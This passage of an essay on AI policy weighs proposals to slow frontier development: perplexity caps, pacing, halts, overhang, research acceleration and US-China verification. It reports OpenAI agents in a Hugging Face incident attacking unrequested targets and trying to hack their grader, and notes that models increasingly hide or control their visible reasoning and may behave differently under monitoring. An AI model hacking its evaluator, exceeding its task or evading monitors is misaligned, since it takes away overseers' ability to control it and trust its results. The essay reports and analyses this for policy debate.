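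In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed directly limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They proposed measuring capability by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recommended a week earlier.

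Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of writing. Testers can then show it new text and record the probability *p* that it gave to each word that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability *p* of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, the same uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Researchers often report the average of −ln *p*, which they call the pretraining loss.

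Better training methods would gradually undermine the computation limits in the MIRI draft treaty. Perplexity has an advantage here because it measures what the training achieved, and so already takes better methods into account. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought it much better than compute for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right measure. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, while acknowledging that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

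Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate on shared measures. But he sees three problems with using loss as a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to do things like write code and solve science problems. Developers could also game the limit, for example by leaving out of their training data the kind of text on which they expect testers to measure the model. And a limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which it doesn't cover.

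Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate the size of this gap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad capability index rose about 52 percent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is not sure it would hold, especially once a cap left companies with no other way to improve their models. They would then presumably work harder on reinforcement learning, and the cap would slow them by less than half. Kaplan's objection therefore seems to be a good reason not to rely on perplexity alone, but halving the pace would still be a large effect.

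Another option is to limit how much compute companies use to make models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that a company under such a limit would try to relabel its capabilities work as something else. The simplest defence is to count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but then the limit would also restrict safety research and the public's access to models. They prefer to exempt some safety and product work and to count doubtful cases as capabilities work.

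### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published a more ambitious plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Lawfare describes it as a detailed policy path to delaying superintelligence. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think that without such a delay, the disruption from highly capable AI would outweigh the benefits. They are closer to supporters of a halt than most public backers of pacing are, because their plan would delay superintelligence itself, while the July signatories asked only for the means to slow down.

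A supplement compares Plan A with other plans the world might follow and gives the authors' guesses at how likely each is. Kokotajlo sorted most possible futures into five groups. Mowshowitz notes that the odds of Plan C or Plan D depend heavily on how much caution counts as "at least a little bit". He doesn't expect companies to be as reckless as possible, but doubts they would often give up their whole lead for safety.

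After the July statement, Kokotajlo revised his probabilities and became substantially more hopeful, because he now thought people were more likely to choose a careful plan. The revision doesn't mean he thought AI had become less dangerous. He stressed that his probabilities were guesses and that his co-authors had made somewhat different ones.

### Objections from both sides

Nate Soares of MIRI went through the July statement clause by clause and called it "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. To the signatories' opening claim that a good future with AI is "not guaranteed", he replied that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 percent, and that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed like this about its safety. He also thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean today's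 security breaches, while many signatories meant the replacement of humanity. He argued that security measures and oversight would be useless once recursive self-improvement was well under way, and would have asked for "the option to stop" before automated research got out of control. He was still glad that the statement existed.

Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but defended the wording. He wrote that the ambiguity was deliberate and that many signatories would not have signed if the statement had used the word "stop". He read the clause on security and oversight as a claim that these measures are necessary, not that they are sufficient. That seems a fair reading, but it does not answer Soares's main complaint. A member of Congress could still read the whole statement without learning that some signatories think everyone might die.

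Other critics think pacing goes too far. Mowshowitz reports that many people see "international tyranny" in any preparation for a global agreement, and that others dismiss such efforts as driven by profit. The commentator Daniel Faggella accepts that tyranny is a real danger but thinks releasing uncontrollable AI is another, and places the July statement between the two. One OpenAI signatory promised to fight both a permanent pause and "endless unachievable gates". The worry about tyranny is reasonable, since the tools for verifying a slowdown would also let governments watch and control a great deal of computing. The signatories did not say who should operate these tools or what would limit their use.

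Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A leading company has an interest in an agreement that keeps everyone in their current position. Martin also sees incentives against slowing, because investors reward growth and AI shares fell in the week after Amodei's essay. The evidence on motive is mixed, and motive probably matters less than who would control the slowdown.

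Amodei's November principles meet some of Karpf's concerns. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. This would go beyond self-regulation, although the company's voluntary measures come first and Congress may never pass the rest.

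Antitrust law creates a more practical difficulty. It generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, so a pact between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to delay better models could look much like a cartel, whatever its purpose. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the statement, named antitrust as one of the obstacles to a slowdown, and Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Pachocki's version may reduce the problem, since each company would adopt the limits individually, but companies that do so because they expect their rivals to do the same may still face some antitrust risk.

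Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, because the limits would keep moving. This is roughly right if each company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough, but too harsh if an independent body decides.

### How much did the signatories agree on?

The July signatories agreed that society should be able to slow automated AI research if safeguards fall behind. This counts as a contestable aim, because people who see tyranny in such preparations reject it. But the aim is modest, since signatories could want the option to slow down while hoping never to use it.

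They agreed on much less about which policies to use. They wanted government support, international cooperation and new technical tools, but did not say what those tools should measure or restrict. Tim Fist noted that the statement did not specify any interventions. He suggested starting with more transparency, more government expertise and better enforcement of chip export controls. A supporter of the national-lead program could accept these measures without wanting to slow American companies at all.

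The statement specifies no trigger, rate or duration for a slowdown. The signatories' comments suggest that they could not all have agreed on when to slow down. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, said that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Other signatories oppose stopping, or don't know whether slowing down will ever be necessary.

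Vagueness therefore made the agreement possible, but the signatories also agreed on something precise, that governments should build the tools for a slowdown before anyone decides whether to use them. People who disagree about how soon a slowdown will be needed can still agree to prepare for one, for the same reason that METR thought people with different forecasts could accept if-then commitments. By December the two companies that had endorsed the statement had become more specific. Anthropic's chief executive wanted outside evaluators and a waiting period in law, and OpenAI's leaders wanted capability limits tied to safeguards. These measures could work together, and Kaplan's reply treated perplexity as one possible part of a larger system. But neither company had proposed a number for the perplexity limit or said what evidence about safeguards would justify lowering it to allow more capable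 models.

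## Whether extra time would make advanced AI safer

A halt, a safety threshold and a waiting period all give people more time, but that helps only if they use it to learn or build something that would otherwise have come too late. Supporters of conditional scaling mostly think that safety researchers learn by studying capable models, while supporters of a halt doubt that such study will ever make superintelligence safe. The two groups therefore disagree about when to stop largely because they disagree about what the extra time would produce.

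### What would researchers do with it?

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can do these things, so researchers can watch them go wrong and try to find out why. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them.

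The incident also explains his urgency. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet. If he is right, companies would have to start slowing down almost immediately to gain the extra year or two he hopes for.

His argument works well for laboratory research but less well for everything else people could do with the time. Governments don't need a capable model to pass a testing law, train inspectors or find out who owns large numbers of chips. A pause in 2023 could have given them a head start on this, though it's doubtful they would have used it before anything had gone wrong.

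Someone could also use this argument to put off a slowdown indefinitely, since next year's models will presumably be more informative than this year's. The best time to stop would be when models are advanced enough to show the important failures but still too weak to do irreversible damage. Amodei evidently thinks that time is now. Many supporters of a halt would agree, but they expect much less from the research.

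### Methods that may not carry over

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that the main difficulty is that researchers have to develop their methods on systems too weak to escape human control, and the methods then have to work the first time anyone applies them to a system that could escape. More practice on the weaker systems makes the methods work better on those systems, but this is poor evidence of how well they will work on stronger ones.

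They could reply that, by Amodei's own comparison, researchers in 2026 are still experimenting on bacteria if a superintelligence differs from today's models as much as today's models differ from those of 2023. He could answer that each generation resembles the next closely enough for researchers to correct their methods as they go. That answer works if dangerous behaviour develops gradually, but not if a model behaves well until it is capable enough to get away with behaving badly.

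People who hold the pessimistic view want a much longer delay, perhaps decades, so that a different and better science of alignment can develop. They also value a halt because nobody builds superintelligence while it lasts. An extra year that taught researchers nothing would be a failure for Amodei's plan, but they would still value it for postponing the disaster they expect.

### Overhang

A common objection to a pause is that progress might jump when it ends. If companies stop training frontier models while chips and training methods keep improving, a stock of unused improvements, called an overhang, builds up.

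The size of the jump depends on what the halt covers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability, or "effective compute", as the product of training compute and the gains from better methods. Suppose each normally grows by a factor of 3 a year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy. After a two-year halt, the first new model could exceed the last old one by these factors:

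| What the halt covers | Growth in compute | Growth in methods | Possible jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs only | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| Training runs and chips | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Training runs and research on methods | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| All of these | 1 | 1 | None |

Developers would also have reached 81 times the old level after two years without a halt, so in this example the halt never makes a dangerous model arrive sooner. But it does prevent anyone from studying the models in between, at 3, 9 and 27 times the old level. This is a serious drawback if safety research depends on gradual experience, and a smaller one if that experience would be misleading anyway. The real jump would probably be smaller than 81 times, because companies pay for chips partly with revenue from new models and need large training runs to learn which methods work at scale.

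Supporters of a halt reply that it can also cover chips and research. The MIRI draft treaty restricts research on more efficient training and better chips, although factories could keep making existing designs. That puts it close to the third row of the table, with a possible ninefold jump. The treaty's administrators could spread this jump over a year by tripling the training limit every six months, so that developers could study a model at each step.

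This answer is good in theory, but it relies on research controls, the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. People who support a halt on training but reject those controls have to accept some overhang.

More chips could also be dangerous without any new training, because their owners could run more copies of the models they already have. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese news report on a Google DeepMind paper, describes a scenario in which someone can run 1,000 copies of a human-level AI and the number grows tenfold each year, reaching 100 million after five years. The paper suggests that these copies, sharing knowledge and thinking much faster than people, would together amount to superintelligence. If so, a halt that begins after models reach human level would have to limit how many copies people run.

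### How fast the time is running out

The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on a combined index of benchmarks (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

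Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Four years of progress at the old pace would take about 3.6 years at 1.1 times that pace, 2.1 years at 1.9 times and 1.4 years at 2.9 times. METR had stronger evidence than it could publish, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full report might not settle the question either.

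Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains that doubling the pace of progress would take a much larger speed-up of researchers. In the example above, a doubled pace means that models improve 81-fold in one year. If compute still contributes a factor of 3, methods have to contribute 27, which is three years' worth of improvement in one. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the rate of discovery takes about nine times as much labour (3²). Because ideas get harder to find, Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers would need to be sped up very roughly tenfold today. A doubled pace also makes overhang worse, because a one-year halt that left research alone could now build up as much as a two-year halt used to.

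Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed its latest model's above-trend score to more compute and investment. The report is evidence against a general acceleration, though it may only mean that Google was behind Anthropic in automating research. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. That is hard to reconcile with the October report unless AI's contribution had grown quickly in between.

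METR also estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The trend seems more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

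These tasks are tidier than most real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolation gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours, while the company data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Some of this gap is expected because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares AI with people who are new to a project, while company staff know their projects well. Naam also had almost no data from Anthropic, where the evidence of acceleration is strongest. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to equate "27 hours" with three days of a researcher's job.

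Faster progress makes delay more urgent, but it doesn't show that delay would be useful. If AI sped up safety research as much as other work, safety research might keep up without anyone slowing down, but some evidence suggests that it doesn't. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is a central part of safety research, and much of the rest also requires judgement that no automatic test can score. The gap may be closing, since the newest models were "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while those a year earlier were clearly below it.

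### Whether safety research is getting anywhere

*Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (May 2026), is the most encouraging result for people who want time to study current models. In experiments on older Claude models, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a separate test made up of fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. So researchers can use existing models to find out which kinds of training carry over to new situations. That weakens the objection that a halt would leave safety researchers with nothing to study, at least for the first year or two.

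That finding doesn't show whether the lesson would hold for a model smarter than its evaluators. Even for current models, the record is mixed. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, since the first describes training that worked unusually well and the second describes what usually happens. Supporters of pacing can reasonably argue that researchers have a promising approach and need time to pursue it, while supporters of a halt can reasonably reply that a method that often fails on today's models is nowhere near ready for superintelligence.

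Monitoring AI models is getting harder. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. The institute says other methods can't yet fully replace reading the reasoning.

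This makes time now more valuable than the same amount later, because researchers may never again have models that are both this capable and this easy to read. But it also weakens Amodei's argument, because if a method stops working as models improve, what researchers learn from today's models may be out of date when they most need it.

### What would change people's minds

A supporter of conditional scaling should become more sympathetic to a halt if safety methods that work on one generation of models keep failing on the next despite serious effort, or if AI development speeds up so much that nobody can finish studying a model before its successor arrives. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks METR's findings already show that time is running out, and writes that "we could stop the labs".

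It is harder to say what would change the minds of people who support a halt. The most persuasive result would be for researchers to develop a method on weak models, publish predictions of how it will perform on much stronger ones, and be right several times in a row. MIRI's suggested conditions for ending a halt include roughly this kind of record. Someone who thinks the gap before superintelligence is unlike any earlier one could dismiss even that record, but then no experiment could show them that it was safe to go on.

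Companies could already publish better evidence about the value of delay. Anthropic put off training its next model for at least six weeks, partly to improve alignment. If it published what its staff learned in that time and what they would have missed without the delay, outsiders would have at least one example of what a few extra weeks can achieve.

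## Whether China can be bound by agreement or must be kept behind

People who agree that extra time would make AI safer disagree about how to get it, because neither the United States nor China wants to slow down while the other carries on. One solution is an agreement under which both slow down and each can verify that the other has done so. Another is to keep China so far behind that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. The MIRI researchers favour an agreement, while Aschenbrenner and Amodei favour keeping China behind.

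Safety measures that cause little delay hardly raise this problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that "even the sign is uncertain". That is plausible for a few weeks of testing before a release, but a slowdown of a year or two could use up the whole American lead.

### When cheating pays

Suppose that both countries sign a pact to hold back. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3. A country that secretly carries on gets 4 if nobody finds out. If the other side finds out in time, the pact collapses, both countries race, and the cheat gets only 1. Let *q* be the chance of detection. Cheating is then worth:

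4(1 − *q*) + 1*q* = 4 − 3*q*

Keeping the pact is worth 3, so cheating is worse on average once *q*, the chance of being caught, exceeds one third. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without catching every violation.

The one-third figure depends on the payoffs. If *R* is the value of mutual restraint, *W* the value of cheating undetected and *D* the value of cheating and getting caught, the chance of detection has to exceed (*W* − *R*) / (*W* − *D*).

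| Assumption | *R* | *W* | *D* | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 3 | 4 | 1 | 33% |
| Winning is worth more | 3 | 10 | 1 | 78% |
| Winning is worth vastly more | 3 | 100 | 1 | 98% |
| The pact leaves a country stuck in second place | 2 | 4 | 1 | 67% |
| The other side punishes cheating | 3 | 4 | −2 | 17% |

Two people can therefore agree about how good inspectors are and still disagree about a treaty. Someone who thinks superintelligence would bring permanent dominance needs almost perfect detection, while someone who thinks the winner would probably lose control of it puts *W* below 3, which leaves nobody a reason to cheat. In practice, the incentive to cheat depends on how the two countries' leaders value winning, and they may not share the experts' fears.

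The same belief drives chip policy. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent the Trump administration may be right* explains that a blockade on the best chips makes sense if superintelligence is close and delaying China by a few years would give America a permanent advantage. The article favoured looser controls because AI progress seemed to have stalled. AI has since advanced enough that this premise no longer holds, so the article's own reasoning now gives more support to a blockade. The same progress also gives China more reason to resist one.

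Each country also has to guess whether the other will keep its word. Suppose that racing without a pact is worth 1 to each country, a pact that both keep is worth 3 to each, and a country that keeps the pact while the other cheats undetected gets 0. With no inspections, a country should join only if it thinks the other is more than 33 percent likely to comply. If inspectors would catch two thirds of violations, and a detected violation would return both countries to racing, the threshold falls to 14 percent. Good inspection can therefore make a pact worth joining despite a lot of distrust, but not if a country is certain the other will cheat.

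Inspectors also have to detect the secret project before it succeeds. If they visit every three months and each visit has a 10 percent chance of exposing the project, four visits in a year give a 34 percent chance of detection, just above the threshold in the basic example. The prospect of AI speeding up research makes people want a pact, but that acceleration would also make the pact harder to enforce. If the project takes only six months, inspectors get two visits and a 19 percent chance of detecting it.

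### What inspectors would have to check

The difficulty of verification depends on the rule.

| Rule | What inspectors must find out | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on training runs | Where the chips are and what they are computing | Undeclared sites |
| A ban on research into better methods | What researchers are working on | Much of the work needs few chips |
| A waiting period before a new model helps to build the next | Which models a company's staff and AI agents use | Inspectors need access inside the company |
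| A limit on capability | How good the best model is, including unreleased ones | A developer can hide its best model, or make it do badly on tests |

Chips are the easiest thing to check because they are physical objects that only a few factories can make and that use a lot of electricity. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a system for checking them. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights they were working on, and developers would keep records of the training run that produced those weights. Inspectors would compare the two, and would also track chip sales to prevent secret stockpiling.

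This could work at declared sites. If a forbidden run uses 1 percent of a country's declared chips, inspectors who examine 41 chips at random have a 34 percent chance of finding at least one that took part, and examining 300 raises the chance to 95 percent. But these odds assume that the owner cannot forge the saved copies or the records, and Shavit's design relied on technical methods that researchers had yet to develop.

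Inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about, and small clusters are hard to find. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips or more, so a country would struggle to hide one completely. It could more easily hide a smaller project that used more efficient methods, or disguise a forbidden run as ordinary work at a known site.

Governments could probably locate and count most large data centres today using satellites, spies and sales records, but they can't yet confirm what a rival's chips are computing without seeing the rival's secrets.

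Both governments also have reasons to fear inspectors. An inspector who can read a model's weights can steal them, and a list of data centres can help an adversary choose targets. Anthropic's embedded evaluators avoid part of this problem because the company invited them in and chose to trust them. A treaty would need inspectors whom both governments trust, or equipment that reveals only whether a rule has been broken.

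### China's reply to a slowdown proposal

In the September essay where he proposed pacing, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that America wants "technological hegemony in AI".

The state-run Global Times collected similar views from three researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms policy, called the proposal groundless and hostile. He pointed out that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, yet wants to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the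 future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

These are mostly objections to the terms and to the person proposing them. They are good evidence that China would reject a pact that left it permanently behind (the fourth row of the payoff table), but they show little about how it would respond to an offer on equal terms. The ministry also treated an executive's essay as evidence of American policy, although Washington had rejected much of what Amodei wanted.

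### A warning about human survival in *Qiushi*

Two months later, 青原 (2026) sounded much more worried in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory. 青原 wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even create safety risks "that threaten human survival". 青原 added that no country could deal with such risks alone.

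jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, collected reactions to the article. Matt Sheehan, an American analyst of Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. Other readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The translation is also uncertain, because some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. But the next words, about unexpected goals and human survival, are hard to read loosely. *Qiushi*'s website printed the passage again on 27 November, in 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so its editors evidently stood by it.

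The article's proposals are much milder than its warning and do not include a slowdown. It calls for technical monitoring, red lines and room for industry to experiment, and would let each country choose its own form of regulation. Because the great powers distrust each other, it suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

An earlier commentary on the same website, 钟言's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), was more explicit. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, 钟言 described loss of control as a real risk and blamed American neglect of safety. 钟言 asked leading companies to develop AI prudently, but insisted that refusing to develop or use it was "by no means" the answer.

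Chinese agencies had published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* before either article appeared. Released in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, it lists loss of human control among the risks of AI and makes preventing it a principle. Because the framework is guidance rather than law, it is better evidence of Chinese officials' concerns than of what they would concede.

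### Chinese experts and laboratories

Fang Binxing, a computer scientist who helped design China's system of internet filtering, said in a speech on 20 November that there is no evidence AI is conscious, but that it doesn't need to be conscious to be dangerous, according to 光明网's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026). He said a system that gives its goal more weight than its constraints will treat human intervention as an obstacle and try to get round it. He blamed reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results. MIRI's researchers make a similar argument about alignment.

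Fang then proposed four limits on AI. It may plan for itself but not rewrite its ultimate goals, and it may improve itself "but not approve its own evolution". It may use resources but not in a loop that lets it keep acquiring more, and it may use tools but not widen its own permissions. The second limit would permit recursive self-improvement as long as people approved each step, and Amodei's proposed waiting period would give them time to decide.

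Fan Yaolin, of a research centre under China's industry ministry, argued in *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* (范, 2026) that people who want a pause and people who chase benchmark records make the same mistake. Both argue about how capable AI should be, when they should first ask whether people can observe, trace and restrain what it does. Fan called for "governable generality" rather than "boundless generality".

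This resembles conditional scaling, but Fan also rejects building a system first and then relying on guardrails and adversarial testing to contain it. Models may behave differently when they detect monitoring, and an attacker needs only one gap. Fan would require control to be built into a system's structure before it is deployed. Since nobody knows how to build such control into superintelligence, this condition, read strictly, would rule out deploying it, though not necessarily developing it.

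These authors wrote or spoke in state-controlled media, where openly calling for a halt to a strategic industry would be risky. The absence of such a call is therefore weak evidence about what Chinese scientists think in private, though it is stronger evidence about what the government wants people to hear.

Chinese companies are also trying to automate AI research. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now expect AI to match people at most things, but not to far exceed them. If that is right, their leaders may see automated research as ordinary engineering, and a pact against it as a sacrifice with no benefit. American companies talked about the danger much more and pursued the same goal anyway, so Chinese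 companies might not change what they build even if they came to worry about it too.

### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI three times in 2026. After Trump visited Beijing in May, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported a Chinese spokesperson's announcement that the two governments would hold talks on AI. In September, after a three-day summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

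Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

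The Chinese record contains almost none of this. The official account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), attributes one sentence on the subject to Xi, who said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks, and keep AI under human control at all times. It mentions neither guardrails nor military AI, though it does say the two sides will draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

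According to the same account, Trump named "superintelligence" as an area for cooperation, but he was probably talking about AI in general, not systems that far exceed human ability. The White House had said in September that the leaders would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Trump then ordered federal agencies to adopt the term.

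On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also told the other leaders that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His opposition doesn't strictly contradict his remark about guardrails, because two countries can make a pact without a global regulator. But a pact to slow AI would eventually have to bind other countries too, and he gave no sign of wanting that.

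Before the Beijing visit, Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) asked whether the two countries could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and risk management. By that standard, they had made modest progress by late November. They had set up a dialogue and a channel for incidents, both of which could matter in a crisis, but they had not published any limit that either country could violate.

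### A verified pause, or a threat of sabotage

Amodei moved closer to supporters of a halt in early December. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei would support a pause in frontier development if it were global and verifiable and included China, but that he warned against the United States delaying alone. In January, Amodei had written that he saw no way to make authoritarian states stop.

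MIRI's draft treaty also requires verification and Chinese membership, so Amodei and MIRI now agree on much of what an acceptable pause would look like. They still disagree about what to do until one is available. Amodei wants democracies to keep building and stay ahead, while MIRI thinks each further step makes the danger greater and the eventual treaty more intrusive. Amodei's verification condition may be stricter than it sounds. He thinks an autocracy that won would gain enormous power, so the payoff example implies that he should insist on a very high chance of detecting violations.

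A different approach relies on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting that rival achieve dominance through it. The sabotage would start with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, escalate to bombing data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they suggested that states agree on which responses count as escalation, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see more of what they are doing.

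Katzke and Futerman treat the likelihood of such attacks as a reason not to race. Hendrycks and his co-authors agree that a race for dominance would provoke them, but hope the threat alone will restrain both sides. In the payoff example, the threat makes getting caught much worse. If *D* falls from 1 to −2, the necessary chance of detection falls from one third to one sixth.

Detection still matters, because a country can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that a rival might miss an advance in methods that needed few extra chips, or learn of it too late. It might also mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance and attack without cause. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubted that AI sabotage could deter as reliably as nuclear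 weapons do. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody has agreed which step towards superintelligence should trigger a response. A company can also rebuild a damaged data centre or move its work elsewhere.

These objections seem strong against relying on MAIM alone. They are weaker against using sabotage to enforce an agreed limit, as in the MIRI draft, because a treaty would define the violation and give inspectors a chance to find it, though the threat would still be weakest against the two countries that matter most.

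### Denying chips while seeking a signature

Amodei wants to keep chips from China now and reach an agreement with it later. Doing both is defensible because a country with fewer chips is less able to cheat, so withholding them could make an agreement safer. China also wants access to chips, which the United States could offer in return for inspections.

The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 until after the Cold War, and this did not stop the two superpowers from signing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972. But by then their nuclear forces were roughly comparable, so neither had to accept a large disadvantage. A freeze on AI would leave China with such a disadvantage if it came while American companies were ahead and had most of the chips.

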